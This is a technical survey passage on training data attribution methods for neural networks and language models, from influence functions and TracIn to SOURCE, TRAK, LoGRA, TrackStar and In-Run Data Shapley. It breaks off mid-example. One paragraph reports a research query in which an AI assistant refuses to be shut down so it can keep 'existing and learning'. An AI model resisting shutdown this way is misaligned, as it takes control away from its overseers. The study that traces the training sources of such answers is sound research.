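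A single backward pass through the training run scores every training example for one query. It starts with the query's gradient $u$ at the final parameters. At each step, it takes the dot product of $u$ with the gradient of each example in the minibatch, scaled by $\eta_t/|B_t|$, and then replaces $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$, which requires only a Hessian-vector product.

The estimate does not require a converged model, a convex loss or an inverse Hessian. Negative curvature, which makes the stochastic series for the inverse diverge, only means that the gap widens for a while, as it would in the real run. The main disadvantage is storage, because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step. For GPT-2 small, at four bytes per parameter, 10,000 steps would take about 5 terabytes. (Later work on exact differentiation reduces this burden.)

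### How a change fades

For a single parameter with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies an early change by $1-0.1\times1=0.9$, so about 12% of the change remains after 20 steps. If the curvature is only 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and 98% remains. Early changes therefore fade quickly in directions that the other data constrain strongly and last much longer in other directions.

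Now suppose training uses the example over and over, and its gradient $g$ stays the same. Its most recent use contributes $0.1g$, the one before $0.09g$, the one before that $0.081g$, and so on. For any curvature $h$ and learning rate $\eta$ with $0<\eta h<2$, the endless sum is

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac1h .$$

With many parameters, $1/h$ becomes $H^{-1}$. An example drawn at random from $n$ has an average weight of $1/n$ in each step, so the total is $\frac1nH^{-1}g$, the influence function. Wang and colleagues derive a similar result for an example used once at a random step. They have to assume that the learning rate is constant and that the parameters and Hessian keep their final values throughout the run, which is far from true of a real network.

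A run on the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the effect of early stopping. It starts at $\theta=0$, uses all four numbers in every step with a learning rate of 0.1, and stops after ten steps, at $\theta=2.61$. Leaving the 10 out of every step gives $\theta=1.08$, a change of $-1.52$. Hara and colleagues' formula predicts $-1.36$ and the influence function $-1.85$. If training continues to the minimum, both estimates become $-1.5$ and the true change is $-2$. The formula corrects for early stopping by following the run, but it is still a first-order estimate.

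In a network, that first-order error can build up from step to step. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues could only prove a bound that grows rapidly with the length of training. Wang and colleagues proved one that doesn't depend on the number of steps, but they assumed that curvature falls during training and that the learning rates add up to no more than a fixed total, however long the run. Their bound has little bearing on long runs at ordinary learning rates. In experiments with an AdamW version of the estimate, Deng and colleagues found that the error grew with both the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

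### Tests on small models

Hara and colleagues used training sets of only 200 examples so that they could rerun SGD with each one left out in turn. They trained logistic regressions and networks with two layers of eight units, then compared the estimated and true parameter changes, each multiplied by the gradient of the validation loss. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The table gives averages over 100 random samples of the data.

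| Data | Logistic regression, Hara and colleagues | Logistic regression, influence function | Network, Hara and colleagues | Network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A tau of 0.45 means that about 73% of pairs are in the right order, so the estimates for networks were useful but far from exact. The comparison also favoured Hara and colleagues' formula over the influence function, because the true values came from the counterfactual run that their formula was designed to approximate.

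They then used the scores to remove harmful images from the training sets of convolutional networks. Over 30 repetitions, removing between 10 and 1,000 images from MNIST, or between 10 and 100 from CIFAR-10, significantly reduced test error. Removing the images that two outlier detectors picked did not help significantly. Tracing back through only the last of the 20 epochs worked about as well as tracing the whole run, and needs far less storage. However, their main comparison favoured last-epoch tracing, because they also removed the images only from the last epoch of retraining.

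### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler method, TracIn, which does not remove any examples. In its idealised form, training uses one example per step, and each example gets credit for the fall in the query's loss during the steps that use it. The credits add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the run. Gradient Shapley assigns credit in the same way, but averages it over many random orders of the examples.

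If two documents state the same fact, TracIn gives all the credit to the one that comes first in training, whereas leave-one-out gives no credit to either. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage.

For small steps, the fall in the query's loss is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the query's gradient and the example's. With minibatches, each example gets its share of this first-order estimate. The practical version replaces the individual steps with $k$ saved checkpoints:

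$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i}).$$

TracIn omits the product of $(I-\eta_tH_t)$ terms in Hara and colleagues' estimate and takes the query's gradient at each checkpoint instead of at the final model. It therefore gives an example full credit for an early improvement even if later training would have made the same improvement without that example.

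In the example with four numbers, the gradients of the query 2 and the training value 10 are 2 and $-6$ at the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of $\frac14$, every further step adds $-0.3$ to the step-by-step TracIn score of the 10, even though the model has stopped changing. After 100 more steps the score has fallen by 30, while the true effect of removing the 10 is still $-2$. With the product included, older contributions fade and the total settles at $-3$, the influence function's estimate.

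*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) also criticises how TracIn models the training trajectory. The idealised version assumes one example per step and SGD without momentum, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues noted that the first-order formula should change for optimisers such as Adam, but expected the checkpoint version to keep its form.

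*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) tested TracIn mainly on finding wrong labels. The experiment used a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to the most plausible wrong class. The images were then ranked by self-influence. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels with TracIn, and less than 50% with influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer. An early checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one found more trucks. Checkpoints saved while the loss was falling quickly were the most informative, since gradients shrink once the loss levels off.

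On MNIST, the first-order estimate of each training step's effect on the loss for a test image had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. This supports the approximation for a single step, but not the claim that the sum of these estimates predicts how a model would behave if trained without a particular example.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keeps the product but needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, typically early, middle and late, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. It also estimates the average effect over random choices of minibatch, so it does not need a record of when training used each example.

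For a segment with $K$ steps, mean learning rate $\bar\eta$ and mean Hessian $\bar H$, two quantities are enough. The first is the fraction of an earlier change that survives the segment:

$$\bar S=(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K\approx e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}.$$

In the one-parameter case with 20 steps, the exponential gives 13.5% where the exact figure is 12.2%. The second is the change that the example's absence causes within the segment. If $\bar g$ is the example's mean gradient and the training set has $n$ examples, summing the geometric series gives

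$$\bar r=\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g .$$

The total effect on the parameters is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the survival matrices of all later segments. With three segments, it is $\bar S_3\bar S_2\bar r_1+\bar S_3\bar r_2+\bar r_3$.

Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula for $\bar r$ multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. This multiplier is close to $1/\sigma$ where the curvature is high and to $\bar\eta K$ where it is low. A damped inverse, $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$, behaves similarly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the first multiplier is 1.00 at curvature 1 and 9.5 at curvature 0.01, while the damped inverse is 0.91 and 9.1. An influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment, where the length of training determines the damping that people otherwise have to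 choose by hand.

Bae, Lin and colleagues also adapted the method to other optimisers. For momentum, they divide the learning rate by $1-\beta$, which multiplies it by ten when $\beta=0.9$. For optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, they include a matrix $P_t$ in each update, so that the factor for a later step becomes $I-\eta_tP_tH_t$. The equivalent damped formula for one segment is

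$$\bar r\approx\frac1n\Big(\bar H+\frac{1}{\bar\eta K}\bar P^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\bar g .$$

The term with $\bar P$ disappears as training gets longer, which is consistent with influence functions not depending on the optimiser. The derivation treats $P_t$ as fixed, so it leaves out the example's own contribution to Adam's second moment. For AdamW, the practical version also replaces the Hessian in the exponential with a diagonal approximation, because the exponential is hard to compute with EK-FAC.

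In the main experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints and took about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same EK-FAC approximation. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much. The comparisons included Hydra, a 2021 method that follows the individual training steps but sets all the later Hessians to zero. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for a small network trained on images of clothing (FashionMNIST), with half the data in each subset.

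| Method | One trained model | Average over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The low scores for Hydra and TracIn suggest that the curvature terms matter a great deal. Across a wider set of regression, image and text tasks, SOURCE scored highest with one model, and with ten models it scored highest on all but CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

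SOURCE should have its largest advantage where a model has not converged or has trained in stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or target values altered. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In another test, a network trained first on digits rotated by four angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth. The task was to predict how removing images from the first stage would affect the final model on the fifth angle. SOURCE can do this directly by multiplying the first segment's contribution by the second segment's survival matrix, while an influence function has to pool the two data sets. In these harder settings, SOURCE using one model usually beat the other methods using ten.

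### Data value embedding

SOURCE averages over the times at which training might have used an example, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the order in which training actually used the examples. Their data value embedding is the estimated parameter change $\delta_T$ for each training example, calculated before anyone chooses a query. Each example's score for a new query is then a single dot product of its embedding and the query's gradient.

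To avoid computing Hessians, they approximate the curvature of each minibatch by the products of its examples' gradients:

$$H_t\approx\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)^\top .$$

This stands in for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The two would agree on average if the labels were drawn from the model's own predictions, but here they are the real labels. With $a_t=\eta_t/|B_t|$, the embedding of an example used at step $s$ becomes

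$$e_s(z)=a_s\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)-a_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\big[\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)\big]\,e_t(z').$$

The calculation starts at the last step, where the sum is empty and the embedding is just the scaled gradient. It then works backwards, adding each minibatch's contribution to a running matrix to avoid revisiting later examples.

Suppose training uses one example per step, every gradient equals 1 and $a_t=0.1$. The last example's embedding is 0.1, the one before it has $0.1-0.1\times0.1=0.09$, and the one before that has $0.1-0.1\times(0.1+0.09)=0.081$. These are the fading contributions from the one-parameter case. The formula also shows that they fade because later examples with similar gradients would have changed the model in much the same way. An example whose gradient is perpendicular to all later ones keeps its full effect.

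For large models, Wang and colleagues save compressed gradients during training and treat each layer separately. They measured speed and storage on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a text collection. Computing the embeddings was 16 times as fast as the equivalent step in LoGRA, which recomputes every training gradient at the final model. Both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space.

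Wang and colleagues checked the embeddings' accuracy on small networks trained with plain SGD on a tenth of MNIST. They retrained without each of 100 random images in turn, keeping the order of the rest. For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the embeddings' estimates had a Spearman correlation with the true effects of 0.82 when the image was removed only from the last epoch and 0.68 when it was removed from all ten. Removal from the last epoch is easier to estimate because few steps remain in which errors can build up. For a fully connected network, the embeddings also did well, while influence functions had almost no correlation with the true effects.

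### Early and late examples

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to compare data from different stages of Pythia's training, after dividing out the learning rate. Examples from a short period at the start had a large influence on the final model. Influence then dropped, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. Their explanation is that early gradients are so large that their effect survives later fading. Once gradients become steadier in size, the amount of similar data still to come matters more, so later examples have more influence. GPT-2 showed the same three phases when trained from scratch on the Pile sample or on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

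The low stretch can affect individual results. Wang and colleagues used a training passage about a military video game as the query for GPT-2. After one epoch, the most influential example was a passage on the history of a war rather than the query passage itself. After the second and third epochs, the query passage ranked first.

These language models were trained with AdamW, but the embeddings use the formula for SGD. Wang and colleagues did not check the embeddings against retraining at this scale. On a GPT-2 trained with AdamW, Deng and colleagues later found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.48 between the SGD formula's scores and the true effects. The broad pattern over time may still be right, since it averages over many examples.

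A separate experiment that doesn't rely on the embeddings also supports it. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia on batches chosen because their gradients were similar to those of validation data. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first 2,000 steps gave about half.

The pattern did not always hold for models that had already been trained. When Wang and colleagues continued training a finished GPT-2 on the Pile sample, influence did not rise towards the end. It did rise on WikiText-103, a much smaller data set. They attribute this rise to overfitting, because the model went through the data three times.

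## Making influence functions affordable for language models, 2021 to 2026

An influence function needs only the final model, which is often all that outside researchers have. But the formula takes too much storage and computation to apply directly to a large language model. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. The formula also needs a gradient for every training example. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so a million of them would fill 16 petabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). Computing the gradients takes about as much work as one pass through the training data. For a large language model, this often costs more than a million dollars, according to *What is Your Data Worth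 to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), and anyone who doesn't store the gradients has to pay again for new queries.

Early work tried to speed up inverting the Hessian. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used Arnoldi iteration, which finds the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from a small sample of the data. Inverting the Hessian along those directions only requires dividing by the eigenvalues. This was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as LiSSA and worked on models with up to 300 million parameters. But it ignores the remaining directions, and Wang and colleagues later found that dropping the low-curvature ones can make attribution much worse.

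### EK-FAC and the Kronecker product

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For each layer, the K-FAC part of this method takes the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ of two small matrices, where $A$ is computed from the layer's inputs and $S$ from its output gradients.

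Take a layer with two inputs and three outputs. It has six weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has 36 entries. If the inputs have the average products below, K-FAC approximates the block by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}2S&S\\S&2S\end{pmatrix},$$

where $S$ is a 3 × 3 matrix. The 4 entries of $A$ and the 9 of $S$ replace the 36. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, 285 million numbers replace 4.5 quadrillion.

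The inverse is just as compact, because $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. If a query's gradient is written as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as the layer's weights, applying the inverse to it gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. The same two small inverses can be used for every query.

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of its factors' eigenvalues. Here $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so if $S$ has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, K-FAC's six eigenvalues are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. EK-FAC replaces these products with six measured values, so it stores 13 numbers for the eigenvectors and 6 for the eigenvalues, or 19 in total for this layer. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores $1+M/P+P/M$ times as many numbers as there are weights, which is 5.25 times as many for the large layer above. Grosse and colleagues therefore split the matrices into smaller blocks for their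 largest models.

In a language model, a layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, and the terms can be correlated. Grosse and colleagues estimated $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the full sums. They included only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters.

The remaining work was computing the training gradients. One way to reduce it was to compute them only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses sequences that express the same idea in other words. The alternative was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. To keep hundreds of queries in memory, Grosse and colleagues multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature and stored the result as a matrix of rank 32. For the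 large layer above, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, and it hardly changed the scores.

On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's scores agreed with the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than plain gradient dot products did. Grosse and colleagues did not compare these scores with retrained models.

### Findings on models of up to 52 billion parameters

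Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each.

Influence was concentrated in the 22-billion-parameter model, where the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But for the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no single sequence had an influence above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Typical answers therefore seem to draw on many sequences. Famous quotations were an exception, with top-ranked sequences that contained the quoted passage.

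In larger models, the most influential training sequences resembled the query in meaning rather than wording. One query was an exchange in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it wants to "continue existing and learning". In the smallest model, a top-ranked sequence was a report on Israeli coalition politics that contained the words "continue existing". In the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer says how much it enjoys working with people. Influence across languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English sequences that were influential for the original query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations.

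The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. For the made-up statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", training sentences had a strong influence if the name came last, even when the rest was reworded. If the name came first, the influence was much weaker and seemed to come from the name alone, since deleting the description of the office made no further difference. Similarly, putting the Mandarin before the English in translation examples reduced their influence on an English-to-Mandarin query by at least a factor of ten in most cases.

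Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to predict new ones, so training on a fact in one order changes the wrong layers for recalling it in the other. However, their scores only describe small changes around the final parameters, so a model might still learn a fact in one order from training on the other.

These results have other limits. The assistant that wrote many of the answers was a larger, fine-tuned model, so the scores reflect what pretraining made possible rather than why the assistant chose one response over another. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens because these sequences often looked irrelevant, but they could not tell whether those scores were errors.

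### Random projection in TRAK

Another way to save storage is to shrink the gradients themselves. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. Approximate the trained network by a function that is linear in its parameters. For a classifier, the output is $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla f$.
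2. Multiply each gradient by a matrix $P$ of random numbers, which turns millions or billions of coordinates into a few thousand.
3. Score the training examples with the formula for logistic regression.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 become 0.3, 0 and −0.1.

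Step 1 relies on retrained parameters staying close enough to the original ones for the linear approximation to hold, as *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains. Step 2 works because of a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss, which guarantees that a random projection into enough dimensions approximately preserves dot products with high probability. If $\phi_i$ is the projected gradient of example $i$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix with these gradients as its rows, the score from one model is

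$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

This is close to an influence function with a Gauss-Newton matrix in the projected space. The factor $1-p_i$ gives little influence to examples the model already predicts correctly and confidently. Park and colleagues dropped the leverage correction, $1/(1-h_i)$, because it made little difference.

On image classifiers and a BERT model, TRAK matched the linear datamodeling scores of datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. But TRAK works best with several trained models, and training several large language models is rarely possible. Projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to 4,000 dimensions also requires a 128-terabyte projection matrix. TRAK's software avoids storing this matrix, but Choe and colleagues still ran out of memory when they tried TRAK on billion-parameter models.

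### Projection inside each layer

LoGRA, the method of Choe and colleagues, shrinks the matrix to about one gigabyte by projecting a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. For a layer with inputs $a_t$ and output gradients $s_t$ at token $t$, the projected gradient is

$$(P_{\text{in}}\otimes P_{\text{out}})\sum_t a_t\otimes s_t=\sum_t (P_{\text{in}}a_t)\otimes(P_{\text{out}}s_t).$$

The right-hand side can be computed without the full gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, projecting the gradient down to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers would take an ordinary projection matrix with 4.1 billion entries, while $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ together have 128,000.

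Choe and colleagues explain why discarding most directions may do little harm. In a damped influence function, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ typically contributes in proportion to $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. With $\lambda=0.01$, this factor is 0.99 for curvature 1 but only 0.09 for curvature 0.001. Projecting onto the directions of highest curvature therefore has a similar effect to damping. This argument justifies the projection only if the damping was appropriate. Projecting onto these directions beat projecting onto random ones on two image tasks but not on GPT-2.

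On small benchmarks, LoGRA predicted the results of retraining slightly less well than EK-FAC but better than the other methods. Its advantage is that its projected gradients are small enough to store. They took up 3.5 terabytes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a billion tokens of text. LoGRA then scored 79,000 pairs of queries and training examples per second on one graphics processor, compared with 12 for EK-FAC. Much of this 6,500-fold difference comes from batching, because LoGRA processed 256 queries at once and EK-FAC processed four. When both processed four, LoGRA was about 130 times as fast.

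### Normalisation and TrackStar

Ordinary influence scores often rank the same few outliers highest for many different queries, because examples with very large gradients have large dot products with almost every other gradient. Choe and colleagues reduced this effect by normalising each score by the training example's self-influence. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method that scales every processed gradient to length 1, so that the score is the cosine of the angle between two gradients.

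Normalisation changes what the score measures. The normalised score favours examples that change the query's loss a lot relative to their effect on the model's losses overall. A long document with a large gradient may have a large leave-one-out effect that this score hides.

TrackStar processes the gradient of an example $z$ as follows:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)^\top G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

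It first divides each coordinate of the gradient by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the second moment kept by Adafactor, an optimiser related to Adam. $P$ is a two-sided random projection, like LoGRA's, that reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the curvature of the projected gradients, with a separate block for each group of layers. The method multiplies both gradients by $R^{-1/2}$, so their product contains $R^{-1}$, as in an influence function.

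Chang and colleagues also adapted $R$ to the task. Their queries all followed templates, as in "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", so large components of the gradients reflected the template instead of the fact. They set $R=\lambda R_{\text{query}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, which shrinks the components the queries share.

To see which parts mattered, they retrieved the ten highest-scoring Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. They then measured how much one extra training step on a retrieved sentence raised an 8-billion-parameter model's probability for the fact.

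| Corrections used | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Unit length | 0.65 |
| Unit length and second moment | 0.71 |
| Unit length and curvature | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.87 |
| All three, with task-adapted curvature | 0.90 |

Normalising to unit length made the largest difference. The second moment added little once the curvature matrix was included. TRAK's top sentences slightly lowered the probability, which Chang and colleagues attribute to its lack of normalisation and its use of one average confidence per example instead of a separate value for each token.

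They then applied TrackStar to the model's entire training set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. The stored gradients took 87 terabytes. (Whether such scores find the documents that state a fact is a separate matter.)

### Smaller stored gradients

Loading stored gradients can take longer than comparing them. When Li and colleagues used LoGRA to score 233,000 training examples for 1,000 queries, the search took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent on loading. Their method, LoRIF, stores each layer's projected gradient as the product of a column and a row. This shortened loading, which cut the search to 11 seconds, and a low-rank approximation of the curvature cut it further to 7. The version of LoRIF used in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

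The compression loses information, but the space it saves allows a larger projection, which in many settings more than makes up for the loss. Li and colleagues used LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

Heo and colleagues went further and stored only one bit per number. They multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of EK-FAC's damped curvature, so that influence becomes an ordinary dot product. They then keep only the directions in which the training gradients are largest, and store the sign of each coordinate and one average size per layer. For example, the coordinates 3, −1 and 2 are stored as +, − and + with a size of 2, and are read back as 2, −2 and 2. They use exact coordinates for the query.

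On GPT-2, this method predicted the effects of retraining better than other compression methods did with 16 times the storage. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. But for these larger models, Heo and colleagues measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, so their comparison would not reveal any errors in EK-FAC itself.

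### Distilling the rankings into an encoder

All of these methods still compute a gradient for every training example at least once. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid most of that work by training a small encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, to imitate gradient-based rankings. They compute gradients for a sample of texts and queries, using only the parameters of LoRA adapters (small matrices added for fine-tuning). They then train the encoder so that the cosines between its vectors correlate with the cosines between these gradients. An extra term in the training objective emphasises the top of each ranking. The trained encoder can score a new text without the large model or a gradient.

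With a 4-billion-parameter target model and a 68-million-parameter encoder, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGRA on the target model and 18 times as fast as LoGRA on a smaller model of the same family. Preparing the encoder takes time, so Influcoder takes less total time than LoGRA on the smaller model only after about 25,000 texts.

Kachler and colleagues also tested whether Influcoder could find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.65 on one data set and 0.71 on another. LESS, a method that computes the gradients, scored 0.66 and 0.76, and Influcoder's encoder without the special training scored 0.54 and 0.55. On the first data set, Influcoder took about six minutes including preparation, while LESS took 80 minutes.

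The encoder does much worse on kinds of text not seen in training. Its targets also leave out the inverse Hessian, so even if it matched them perfectly, it would predict only gradient similarity. The main test of its rankings averaged each text's influence over 800 queries, so it is weak evidence of how well the encoder ranks texts for a single query.

### Which methods take account of the optimiser

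Of the methods in this section, only TrackStar and LESS use information from the optimiser. EK-FAC, TRAK, LoGRA, LoRIF, the one-bit method and Influcoder do not, and neither does the original influence function. According to Chang and colleagues, LESS adjusts gradients with estimates of Adam's first and second moments.

TrackStar's correction differs from an Adam or Adafactor step because it divides the query's gradient by $\sqrt V$ as well as the training gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and both the training example and the query have exactly these gradients. In a plain dot product, the first parameter contributes 1 and the second contributes $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. Dividing only the training gradient by $\sqrt V$, as an adaptive optimiser does, raises the second contribution to 0.01. Dividing both gradients raises it to 1. Chang and colleagues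 point out that dividing both amounts to a diagonal approximation of the curvature. Like SOURCE, TrackStar treats the second moment as fixed.

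## Shapley values from a single training run, 2024 to 2025

Estimating Data Shapley values by retraining takes thousands of training runs, too many for large language models. The resulting values are also averages over models trained on many different subsets of the data, whereas the question is often about one particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a method called In-Run Data Shapley, which treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's minibatch, and the payoff is how much the step lowers the loss on a validation example, which serves as the query. An example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values in the steps that used it.

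### First-order values

For a subset $S$ of the minibatch $B_t$, let

$$\theta_{t+1}(S)=\theta_t-c_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),\qquad c_t=\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|},$$

be the parameters after an SGD step that uses only the examples in $S$. The divisor remains the full batch size, as in Hara and colleagues' counterfactual run. The payoff is

$$U_t(S)=\ell(q;\theta_t)-\ell\big(q;\theta_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

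Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so helpful examples have negative values in their formulas. Here a positive value still means that the example helped.

A minibatch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, far too many to try at every step. But a single step moves the parameters only a little, so the loss is close to a straight line over that distance:

$$U_t(S)\approx\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\big(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1}(S)\big)=c_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

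The payoff is now a sum with one term per example. Adding $z$ raises it by the same amount whatever else is in $S$, so averaging over subsets changes nothing, and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_z^{(t)}=c_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

The linearity axiom then allows these values to be added up over the steps of the run.

Wang and colleagues point out that this is the step-by-step TracIn score. Their derivation gives the score a basis in game theory but does not favour Shapley's weights over any others, because when every marginal contribution of an example is the same, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect within the step also equal the Shapley value.

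### Second-order values

A more accurate approximation includes the curvature of the query's loss. Write $g_z$ and $g_q$ for the gradients of the training example and the query at $\theta_t$, and $H_q$ for the Hessian of the query's loss. Adding $z$ to $S$ now raises the payoff by

$$c_t\,g_q^\top g_z-\frac{c_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_q\,g_z-c_t^2\,g_z^\top H_q\sum_{j\in S}g_j .$$

In a random order, each of the other examples comes before $z$ half of the time. The last sum therefore averages to half the sum over the rest of the minibatch, which gives

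$$\phi_z^{(t)}=c_t\,g_q^\top g_z-\frac{c_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_q\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j .$$

The new term accounts for the interaction between $z$ and the rest of its minibatch. Suppose the query's loss is $\frac12\theta^2$, the current parameter is 1, and the minibatch holds two identical examples, each with a gradient of 1. With $c_t=0.1$, the first-order values are 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2. But the step moves $\theta$ to 0.8, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, a fall of 0.18. The second-order values are 0.09 each, which add up to 0.18.

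Wang and colleagues suggest that this term lowers the value of an example with many near-copies in the training set. However, the sum covers only the current minibatch. A copy used in an earlier step can lower an example's value only by having changed the parameters, and a copy used later cannot lower it. With minibatches of 16 drawn from a large collection, most copies never appear in the same minibatch.

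### The ghost dot-product

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the minibatch's total loss in one backward pass. The formulas above use a separate gradient for each example, and computing those one at a time takes a backward pass per example. The ghost dot-product computes the dot products without forming the separate gradients. It adapts a technique from privacy-preserving training that computes gradient lengths in a similar way.

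Take a layer that multiplies its input, the activation vector $a$, by a matrix of weights. Let the error vector $s$ hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the outer product $s\,a^\top$, so the dot product of two gradients is

$$\big\langle s_z a_z^\top,\;s_q a_q^\top\big\rangle=(s_z^\top s_q)\,(a_z^\top a_q).$$

For example, let $s_z=(1,2)$, $a_z=(3,1)$, $s_q=(2,1)$ and $a_q=(1,-1)$. The two gradients are

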